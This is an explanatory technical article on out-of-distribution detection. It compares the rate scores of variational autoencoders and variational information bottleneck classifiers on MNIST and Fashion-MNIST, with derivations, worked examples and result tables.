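# Generative and classification latent codes for out-of-distribution detection

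## What does it mean to detect novel inputs from a latent code?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether a single input comes from a source other than a model's training data. Many detectors work on a latent code, the short list of numbers into which a neural network compresses the input. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018; revised 2019) suggests that "latent codes learned from generative objectives are more useful" for OOD detection than codes from a network that learns only to classify. The paper is mainly about ensembles of generative models. It makes this suggestion in one sentence and supports it by comparing two detectors on small image datasets.

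Anyone who deploys an image classifier already has an encoder, because the classifier computes a code on the way to its label. If that code is good enough, the classifier can also detect novel inputs with almost no extra computation. Otherwise, somebody has to train and run a second model of the inputs themselves. Choi and colleagues favour the second model. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue nearly the opposite, that a detector built without labels can miss exactly the novelty that matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt both approaches.

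### The task and its kinds of novelty

Suppose a shop trains a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 images in ten classes of clothing and accessories, and a customer uploads a handwritten "1". The classifier has no output for "not clothing", so it will return one of the ten classes, quite possibly "trouser", and may do so with high confidence. A detector should flag the digit before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

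The thumbnails that resemble the training set are familiar, or in-distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define this contrast formally in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, and say they could not find a formal definition in earlier work. A second distribution counts as OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of the second distribution's probability and essentially none of the familiar distribution's. The region consists of pairs of input and label, so a new class counts as OOD even if its images look like familiar ones. The detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, which is higher for more novel inputs, and flags $x$ when the score reaches a threshold, $S(x) \ge \lambda$.

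Choi and colleagues concede that this problem can look ill-posed, since the detector has to compare two distributions using a single draw from one of them. But a service that answers anonymous users is in that position. Collecting novel inputs and adding a "none of the above" class for them does not reliably solve the problem. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which lie closer to the familiar classes. Most OOD research therefore assumes that the detector's builder has only familiar data.

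Novelty comes in two broad kinds. Semantic shift is novelty in what the input shows, such as a digit or a hat when the training data contained neither. Covariate shift is novelty in appearance while the classes stay the same, such as a shirt in bad light. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, that leaves the distribution of labels given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, unchanged. Semantic shift changes $P(Y)$, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this also changes $P(X)$. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. The handwritten "1" differs from the training data on both, because it is a new kind of object and consists of thin pen strokes, while the clothing has broad grey areas. A detector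 that flags it may be responding to either difference.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. In most applications a classifier should handle blurry photographs, and Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues allow exceptions for medical imaging and other high-risk uses, where a model should refuse anything unlike its training data. The dispute directly affects the claim because Choi and colleagues' tests count mirrored and upside-down clothing as novel. Under the stricter semantic definition, accepting an upside-down shirt is not an error.

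Benchmarks also sort semantic novelty into near and far. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues classed other photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. For the much larger ImageNet, they sorted datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The labels also depend on the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) lists Fashion-MNIST as near for a model trained on handwritten digits, because the backgrounds look alike, and as far for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

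### How to grade a detector

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. With $m$ familiar scores $f_i$ and $n$ novel scores $g_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g_j > f_i],$$

and a tie counts as half.

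Suppose three small images of clothing score 1, 2 and 7, and three of digits score 4, 6 and 9. The digits at 4 and 6 each score higher than two of the garments, and the digit at 9 scores higher than all three. The digit therefore has the higher score in 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 78%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing the 9 with 900 would not change it.

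A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and one that scores well below that ranks novel and familiar inputs backwards. Sometimes a flawed test causes this. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got 32.6% on a benchmark of scanned documents and traced the score to a "novel" class that the model had trained on. After the class was removed and the model retrained, the same detector scored 91.1%.

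The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) measures performance at a single threshold. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) gives the common reading, in which one sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and then measures the share of novel inputs that also pass. Lower is better. With only three garments, all three have to pass, so the threshold is just above 7 and two of the three digits (67%) also pass.

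Authors define FPR@95 differently. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positives. Taken literally, their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones, which is 33% of the garments in the example. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, treats novel inputs as positive for the AUROC but applies the 95% to familiar data. The AUROC is the same whichever group is positive, so it is safer to compare across papers.

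### Codes, objectives and information

An encoder is the part of a network that maps an input $x$ to its latent code $z$. The simplest encoder is a deterministic function, $z = e(x)$, which might turn the 784 pixel values of a thumbnail into 16 numbers. A stochastic encoder outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$, so each input is spread over a small region of code space.

What the code ends up containing depends on the training objective. A classification objective asks only for the label and minimises

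$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability and the prediction passes through $z$. A generative objective ignores labels and asks the network to reconstruct the data or to model its probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

(Some generative models minimise a bound on this quantity instead.) Choi and colleagues illustrate the worry about classification with a contrived two-class task that a network can solve perfectly from the first pixel. The network may discard every other pixel, and it will then classify any image with confidence, provided the first pixel has a typical value.

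Information theory puts numbers on how much a code retains. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

For ten equally common clothing classes it is $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

A code that always identifies the class carries the full 3.32 bits about the label. Three of the ten classes are footwear, and a code that reveals only whether the item is footwear carries 0.88 bits.

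A code can also hold information about the image that has no bearing on the label. Yang, Yu and Desell use a standard split,

$$I(X;Z) = I(X;Z \mid Y) + I(Z;Y),$$

in which $I(Z;Y)$ is predictive information and the other term is superfluous. "Superfluous" here means of no use for the label. Much of the disagreement over the claim is about whether it is also of no use for detection: the thin strokes of a handwritten "1" don't help to tell a coat from a dress, but they may be what gives the digit away.

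The remaining quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $q$ departs from a reference distribution $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\log_2\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is zero when the two distributions agree. If $q$ gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $p$ gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping $q$ and $p$ changes it to 0.74 bits, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. For continuous codes, an integral replaces the sum. The rate, the detection score that Choi and colleagues compared, is the KL divergence between one input's code distribution and a reference distribution over codes.

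Mutual information is an average over the training distribution, so a high value does not ensure that the code separates novel inputs from familiar ones. A code trained on clothing images can carry a great deal of information about them and still map a digit to the same place as a pair of trousers.

### The code, the density model and the score

When a paper reports that one kind of code detects novelty better than another, its results usually combine the effects of three separate choices: what information the code holds, what density model is fitted to the codes of familiar inputs, and what score the detector uses.

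If an encoder maps a digit and a pair of trousers to the same code, no later step can tell them apart. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the novel class. Dog codes overlapped heavily with cat codes, and a score based on Mahalanobis distance (distance to the nearest class average, scaled by the spread of the codes) reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

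A poor AUROC alone doesn't prove that the information is missing. To check, Li and colleagues train an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both familiar and novel codes, which no real detector has. They treat the oracle's error as the minimum for any detector that uses the code. This is a little too strong, because a curved boundary might separate codes that a linear one cannot. A high oracle score does show that the information is there, though detectors often fail to use it. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in code space that best separated familiar from novel inputs, Mahalanobis detection improved by more than 10 points on average. But they needed novel data to pick the directions, and the directions that suited one novel dataset made detection worse on others.

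Balachandran's text experiments show the same pattern as Li and colleagues', but the gap is larger. With a newsgroup on Macintosh hardware as the novel class, every detector without access to novel examples scored between 51% and 60%, while a supervised linear reader scored 88.2%. His reader's input is a summary of how the network's codes change when he switches off parts of the network, so the result isn't a direct test of the plain code. The paper is also a single-author preprint.

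The density model has a large effect of its own. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took ready-made ResNet-18 classifiers, left the codes fixed and varied what they fitted on top. Their AUROCs for near novelty, in per cent, were:

| Fitted over the codes | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate (a small bump on each training code) | density | 59.6 | 50.7 |
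| Gaussian mixture | density | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| Single Gaussian | density | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| Diffusion model | density of the code | 87.3 | 52.2 |
| Diffusion model | density after mapping the code to noise | 89.4 | 59.1 |
| Diffusion model | denoising loss, compared across likely classes | 87.7 | 80.9 |

A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, and one can use it to compute densities. On CIFAR-10, replacing the kernel estimate with the diffusion model adds almost 28 points to the density score without any change to the code. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the same kind of diffusion model does worse than a single Gaussian, perhaps because it was too small for 200 classes, as the authors suspect. The last three rows also differ only in the score, and on ImageNet-200 that alone moves the result from 52.2% to 80.9%. (The best of those scores uses the classifier's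 five likeliest labels, so it draws on more than density.)

All of these codes come from classifiers. Järve and colleagues fit a generative model over classification codes, but they don't learn the codes with a generative objective. Choi and colleagues' claim concerns only codes learned that way.

A more accurate density model does not necessarily detect novel inputs better. The best possible score for separating two known distributions is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$, and a density model supplies only the denominator. Järve and colleagues show that low density is an optimal score if novel inputs are spread uniformly, since the numerator is then constant. But whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates, because stretching one part of the code space makes a uniform distribution uneven. The choice of code therefore includes an assumption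 about where novel inputs will fall.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of the assumption failing. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, novel inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1, and the density model is a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ can be chosen. The exact model, with $\mu = 0$, ranks inputs by their distance from zero and has an AUROC of 85.5%. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the model describes the familiar data very badly, but it ranks inputs by $x$ itself and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. They also found that a worse fit could improve detection in real codes. They started from Gaussians fitted to the ImageNet codes of a larger network, ResNet-50, and degraded the fit step by step, and detection improved at every step.

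Of the three choices, the comparison behind the 2019 claim holds only the score fixed. Both detectors use a rate, but each has its own encoder and its own reference distribution over codes, so a difference in AUROC could come from either the encoder or the reference distribution.

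## How do a VAE and a VIB each assign a rate to an input?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) and a variational information bottleneck (VIB) classifier compute the rate of an input with the same formula. It compares the input's code distribution, $q(z \mid x)$, with the reference distribution $m(z)$, the code marginal, which the VAE literature calls the prior:

$$R(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,m(z)\big).$$

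The decoder and the label do not appear in this formula and affect the rate only through training, when the decoder's task determines which codes the encoder learns to produce.

### The two losses

A VAE's decoder reconstructs the image from the code, and a VIB's decoder predicts the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(x \mid z)]}_{\text{distortion } D} + \beta R, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{VIB}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z)]}_{\text{label cross-entropy } C} + \beta R.$$

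Here $R$ is the average of $R(x)$ over the training data, and $\beta$ is a weight that the builder chooses. A standard VAE has $\beta = 1$, while a β-VAE has an adjustable $\beta$.

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the VIB and tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The encoder takes 784 pixel values and outputs 256 means $\mu$ and 256 standard deviations $\sigma$, and the decoder is a single linear layer that gives probabilities for the ten digits. Replacing that layer with a network that outputs 784 pixel probabilities, and changing the target from $y$ to $x$, turns the classifier into a β-VAE without any change to the encoder or the rate term. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists the VAE as a special case of the information bottleneck, with $Y = X$, $\beta = 1$ and a fixed prior.

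The VAE and the VIB are also trained in a similar way. Each network draws a code as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. Because the noise doesn't depend on the network's weights, gradients can pass through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the encoder.

The prediction terms differ greatly in size. Suppose a VAE's decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of each of an image's 784 black-or-white pixels. Its distortion is $784 \times (-\ln 0.9)$, about 82.6 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) A classifier that ignores the image and gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy of only $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats. The same $\beta$ therefore has very different effects in the two models.

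### Where the losses come from

The VIB approximates an older principle, the information bottleneck, which looks for a code that is informative about the label but holds limited information about the input. The quantity to maximise is

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta I(X;Z).$$

For a neural network, neither term can be computed in general, because both depend on the overall distribution of codes, $q(z) = \int p(x)\,q(z \mid x)\,dx$, which integrates over all possible inputs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues replace each term with a bound, using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

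Take the information about the input first. By definition,

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{q(z)}\right].$$

The average rate has the same form, with $m(z)$ in place of $q(z)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm splits it in two:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{q(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{m(z)}\right] = I(X;Z) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,m(z)\big) \;\ge\; I(X;Z).$$

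The average rate is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, the information that the code carries about the input. The excess measures how poorly the code marginal $m(z)$ fits the training codes as a group, and it is zero only when $m(z) = q(z)$. The bound applies only to the average, so a single input may have a rate well above or below $I(X;Z)$.

For the label, $I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$. The decoder $p_\theta(y \mid z)$ approximates the true label probabilities $p(y \mid z)$, and any error in it adds to the cross-entropy:

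$$C = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid z)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid z)\big)\big] \;\ge\; H(Y \mid Z).$$

Hence $I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - C$. Putting the two bounds together gives

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta I(X;Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - C - \beta R = H(Y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{VIB}}.$$

The entropy of the labels is a constant of the dataset, so lowering the VIB loss raises a lower bound on the bottleneck objective.

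The VAE loss usually comes from a different starting point, the probability that the model gives to the image. One writes that probability as an average over codes from the encoder and applies Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\frac{m(z)\,p_\theta(x \mid z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)] - R(x).$$

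With $\beta = 1$, then, the VAE loss is an upper bound on the generative objective $-\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)]$.

An information-theoretic reading also exists, but it takes some care. Setting $Y = X$ in the bottleneck objective leaves $(1-\beta)\,I(X;Z)$, which trades a quantity off against itself. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues get round this by penalising the information that the code carries about which training example it came from, and the bounds then produce the β-VAE loss. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, use the same bounds to place the information between two measurable quantities:

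$$H(X) - D \;\le\; I(X;Z) \;\le\; R.$$

### The effect of beta and the information each task needs

With weight $\beta$ on the rate, an extra nat of rate lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than $\beta$ nats. For a classifier, the possible reduction is small. Ten equally likely labels hold only 3.32 bits, so a code can reduce the label cross-entropy by at most that much. Once the code identifies the class, any further rate only increases the total loss.

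Reconstruction can use a much higher rate than classification, because each further bit about the image can lower the distortion. Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs* that a VIB can discard whatever the label doesn't depend on without losing accuracy, but that in a VAE $D \ge H(X) - I(X;Z)$, so any information the code loses raises the lowest distortion a decoder could reach.

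A typical VAE rate on MNIST is about 26 nats. In *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise*, Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues (2019) measured a rate of 26.2 and a distortion of 63.6 for an ordinary VAE on black-and-white MNIST digits. The unit is evidently the nat, since the two add up to 89.8, close to the 80 or so nats that Alemi, Poole and colleagues report for their best models. The rate is therefore 37.8 bits, more than eleven times the information in the labels.

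A VIB's rate can be well above the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of MNIST's ten classes. In the MNIST experiments of Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, the error rate rose sharply when the information fell below that level, at a $\beta$ of about 0.01, but the best classifiers had rates of 10 to 100 bits. On ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes need at most 10 bits, their most accurate VIB used about 45. When $\beta$ is 0.01, ten surplus bits add only a tenth of a bit to the loss, so training does little to remove them. The VAE's 38 bits are within the range of the good VIBs, so the size of a rate doesn't show which objective trained the encoder.

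A VIB needs a $\beta$ below 1. Tavakoli and Bose (2026) prove in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* that when $\beta$ is 1 or more, a code that ignores the input is optimal. A code cannot hold more information about the label than about the input, so each nat of label information requires at least one nat of rate. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the encoder's standard deviations shrink towards zero and the network becomes almost deterministic. The rate then grows very large, and in the ImageNet model with $\beta = 0$ it reached more than 10,000 bits.

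In a VAE the outcome at a given $\beta$ depends heavily on the decoder. Alemi, Poole and colleagues varied $\beta$ in a model with an unusually powerful one, which predicts each pixel from the earlier pixels as well as from the code:

| $\beta$ | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Reconstructions of MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | nearly pixel-perfect |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | same class and stroke width, different details |
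| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | unrelated to the input |

The last two models have almost the same total, 80.3 and 80.6 nats, but only one has a usable code. A VAE can thus fit the data well and still have a rate that is useless as a detection score.

Papers differ in where they put $\beta$. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) puts it on the prediction term, so a larger $\beta$ means less compression. Tavakoli and Bose use $\lambda$ for the weight on the rate.

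### Working out the rate of one input

Most VAEs and many VIBs use a Gaussian encoder with a separate mean and standard deviation for each dimension, and a standard normal code marginal. The rate then has a closed form. In one dimension, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

$$\ln\frac{q(z \mid x)}{m(z)} = -\ln\sigma - \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{z^2}{2}.$$

Under the encoder's distribution, $(z-\mu)^2$ averages $\sigma^2$ and $z^2$ averages $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Substituting these and adding up the dimensions gives

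$$R(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right) \text{ nats}.$$

In a two-dimensional code with $\sigma = 0.5$ in both dimensions, each dimension contributes $\frac{1}{2}(0.25 - 1 + 1.386) = 0.318$ nats to the rate, whatever its mean. The mean vector $\mu$ adds half its squared distance from the origin. An input at $\mu = (1,0)$ has a rate of $0.636 + 0.5$, about 1.14 nats. At $\mu = (3,0)$ the rate is $0.636 + 4.5$, about 5.14 nats.

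| Mean $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| (3, 0) | 0.5 | 5.14 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 3.62 |

The rate rises when the code lies far from the origin, which fits the intuition about novelty, but it also rises when the encoder is precise, which has no obvious connection with novelty. The input in the last row is encoded at the origin and still has a higher rate than the one at $(1,0)$, because its standard deviation is five times smaller.

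An input whose code distribution equals the prior has a rate of zero, the lowest possible value, so a detector that flags high rates will not flag it, even if it is unlike the training data. A rate of zero is unusual in the sense that the average rate of training images is above zero, since it is at least the information that the code carries about them.

### Learned code marginals

The standard normal is convenient, but it may describe the training codes badly. Suppose a one-dimensional encoder maps half the training images to a mean of −3 and the other half to +3, always with $\sigma = 0.5$, and maps a novel image to 0. The code carries one bit, or 0.69 nats, about the image. The rates depend on the code marginal as follows:

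| Code marginal | Rate of a familiar image (nats) | Rate of the novel image (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 4.82 | 0.32 |
| One Gaussian fitted to the training codes | 1.81 | 1.32 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, at −3 and +3 | 0.69 | 13.85 |

With the standard normal as the marginal, the novel image wrongly gets a lower rate than the familiar one, because its code lands in the gap between the two clusters, where the marginal peaks. Fitting the mean and variance brings the rates closer together but leaves the order wrong. Only the mixture matches the real distribution of codes, and it lowers the familiar image's rate to exactly the information in the code. The example exaggerates the problem, since training with a standard normal would have pulled the clusters towards the origin. But a marginal that cannot represent gaps will still give low rates to inputs whose codes fall into them.

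Bozkurt and colleagues note that a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance adds no flexibility to a VAE, because the encoder and decoder can absorb any shift or stretch of the code. The useful alternatives have more complicated shapes. Alemi, Poole and colleagues tried two:

- A normalising flow passes a Gaussian through an invertible network, which can bend it into a complicated distribution whose density is still computable.
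- The VampPrior is a mixture whose components are the encoder's own code distributions for a set of artificial inputs. Training adjusts those inputs, and in their version the mixture weights as well.

For VIBs, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, used a mixture of 200 Gaussians over a three-dimensional code.

With such marginals the KL divergence usually has no closed form, and one estimates it by sampling. The detector draws $S$ codes $z_s = \mu + \sigma\epsilon_s$ from the encoder's distribution and averages the log ratio:

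$$\hat{R}(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[\log q(z_s \mid x) - \log m(z_s)\big].$$

The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and individual terms can be negative even though the rate never is. For the input at $(1,0)$ in the two-dimensional example, an estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of 0.90 nats around a true rate of 1.14 nats. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.09 nats. The extra samples add little computation when the code is small, because the encoder, which usually takes the most computation, runs only once per image.

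A more flexible marginal may change the average rate very little. On MNIST, Brekelmans and colleagues got an average rate of 26.2 with the standard normal, 26.3 with a VampPrior and 26.1 with a flow. The rates are presumably close because each encoder adapts to the marginal it trains with. Those averages cover only familiar digits, so we can't tell from them whether the marginal affects the ranking of novel images.

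### From a rate to a decision

To set up the detector, the shop that trained its model on Fashion-MNIST clothing takes, say, 1,000 clothing images that it kept out of training, computes their rates and sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that the highest 5% reach it. The detector will then wrongly flag about one garment in twenty. The images must be held out because the network has already adapted to its training set. Bozkurt and colleagues found that even VAEs with simple three-layer networks memorised their training data.

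When a customer uploads an image, the encoder computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the detector calculates $R(x)$ from the closed form or from samples and flags the image if $R(x) \ge \lambda$. Suppose the threshold in the two-dimensional example is 4 nats. A handwritten "1" with its code at $(3,0)$ has a rate of 5.14 and is flagged, while one at $(1,0)$ has a rate of 1.14 and passes. Both models follow this procedure, and neither needs its decoder to do so. Each model needs its own threshold, since a rate of 20 nats might be ordinary for one and extreme for the other.

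For a classifier, the rate can provide information that the predicted label does not. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon show a handbag with an unusually long handle that their VIB classified with high confidence but gave a high rate. Some garments had low rates even though the classifier was uncertain between two classes. Alemi et al. interpret the code marginal as a density model of the training data in code space, which makes the rate a measure of how unusual an input's code is.

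That interpretation has a weakness, which also applies to the VAE. Both losses average the rate over training images, so training holds down the rates of clothing images but sets no target for the rates of digits. Whether a digit gets a higher rate than a shirt depends on how the encoder happens to handle images it wasn't trained on.

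## What did the direct comparison of the two rates find?

In a 2018 study of uncertainty, Alemi and colleagues trained a VIB on Fashion-MNIST clothing images and found that its rate detected all four sets of novel images better than its prediction entropy did. Choi and colleagues later compared the VIB's rate with a VAE's. The VAE won eight tests and the VIB six, and their averages were almost the same. This is weak support for a general claim about generative codes, and the two models also differed in much more than their objective.

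### The VIB rate in 2018

The prediction entropy measures how undecided the classifier is:

$$H(y \mid x) = -\sum_i p(y_i \mid x)\log p(y_i \mid x).$$

It is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes and close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one class. Unlike the rate, it can be computed for any classifier.

Alemi and colleagues built their VIB with a small residual network as the encoder and a code of only three dimensions. With every image, they also gave the network five extra 28×28 grids of learned numbers. These "location-aware" inputs are the same for all images, and they let the network treat the top of the frame differently from the bottom. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier in which the same kind of network passed 128 numbers straight to the output layer. The VIB classified 92.8% of test images correctly and the ordinary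 classifier 92.9%, so limiting the code to three dimensions barely reduced accuracy.

The AUROCs for novel images, in per cent, were:

| Novel images | VIB, rate | VIB, entropy | Ordinary classifier, entropy | Ordinary classifier, entropy at temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.6 | 90.8 | 87.3 | 99.2 |
| MNIST digits | 92.7 | 83.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |
| Clothing, mirrored left to right | 68.7 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 67.8 |
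| Clothing, upside down | 89.7 | 86.4 | 85.6 | 92.1 |

On digits, the rate beat the entropy by 9.5 points and lowered the FPR@95 from 63.3% to 27.3%. The shop in the earlier example would make far fewer mistakes at a practical threshold.

Much of the shortfall on mirrored clothing comes from images that nobody could reliably call novel. Fashion-MNIST's shoes nearly all point left, so a mirrored sneaker looks wrong, but a mirrored T-shirt still looks like an ordinary T-shirt. The rates of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots rose clearly when the images were mirrored, while those of most other classes barely changed. If the three footwear classes were perfectly detectable and the other seven not at all, the AUROC would be $0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 50 = 65\%$, not far from the 68.7% in the table.

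The order reversed when the task was to detect the classifier's mistakes. All the images in this test are ordinary clothing, and a good score is higher for the garments that the VIB misclassifies. The entropy had an AUROC of 91.2% and the rate 84.7%. This fits the garments mentioned earlier, which had low rates although the classifier split its prediction between two classes.

Familiar images also get high rates when they are unusual. One test used a version of the model with a two-dimensional code, on 10,000 ordinary test images and the same images upside down. Only five of the ten highest rates belonged to upside-down images. The other five included two photographs that each showed two pairs of trousers, which is rare in the dataset, and two of odd-looking coats. The codes for all ten images lay either near a boundary between classes or far from the regions where most codes fall.

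The last column of the table shows the ordinary classifier with temperature scaling, which divides a trained classifier's raw outputs by a constant, here 100, before turning them into probabilities. This flattens the probabilities and needs no retraining. With it, the ordinary classifier beat the VIB's rate on noise and upside-down clothing, but lost to it on digits and, narrowly, on mirrored clothing. (Temperature scaling also made the classifier worse at detecting its own errors, lowering its AUROC from 91.3% to 74.7%.) The VIB's rate was therefore a good detector among those a classifier offers, but not clearly the best.

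### The fourteen paired tests

Choi and colleagues trained a VIB and a VAE on MNIST, and another of each on Fashion-MNIST, and used the rate as the detection score for all four. They tested each model on seven kinds of novel input. Three were other datasets: Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in different typefaces, and whichever of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the model had not trained on. Two were random noise, and two were flipped versions of the model's own test images. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

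| Trained on | Novel images | VIB rate | VAE rate | VAE minus VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 97.1 | 99.1 | +2.0 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 98.6 | 99.9 | +1.3 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 85.0 | 100 | +15.0 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 76.6 | 100 | +23.4 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 99.2 | 100 | +0.8 |
| MNIST | Mirrored digits | 63.7 | 60.0 | −3.7 |
| MNIST | Upside-down digits | 75.1 | 61.8 | −13.3 |
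| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 94.3 | 83.2 | −11.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 89.6 | 92.8 | +3.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 94.1 | 87.1 | −7.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Uniform noise | 79.6 | 99.0 | +19.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian noise | 89.3 | 100 | +10.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mirrored clothing | 66.7 | 53.4 | −13.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Upside-down clothing | 90.2 | 58.6 | −31.6 |

The VAE wins five of the seven tests for models trained on MNIST but only three of the seven for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Adding up the columns gives

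$$\text{VIB: } \frac{1199.1}{14} = 85.65, \qquad \text{VAE: } \frac{1194.9}{14} = 85.35,$$

or 85.7% and 85.4% after rounding. The VAE has more wins and the VIB has the higher mean, by 0.3 points.

Neither lead is convincing. If each test were a fair coin toss, fourteen tosses would split 8–6 or more unevenly 79% of the time. The tests also aren't independent, because all fourteen pairs come from the same four models. The table gives only one figure per test, without error bars, so we can't tell whether a second training run would reverse the close results.

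The overall means hide a clear pattern, which appears when the tests are grouped by the kind of novelty:

| Kind of novel input | Tests | VAE wins | VIB mean | VAE mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4 | 4 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
| Other datasets | 6 | 4 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| Flipped test images | 4 | 0 | 73.9 | 58.5 |

The VAE's rate detects noise almost perfectly but is not much better than guessing on flipped images. The VIB's rate does worse on noise and better on flipped images. On the six tests with other datasets, which come closest to the usual meaning of semantic shift, their means differ by only 0.6 points.

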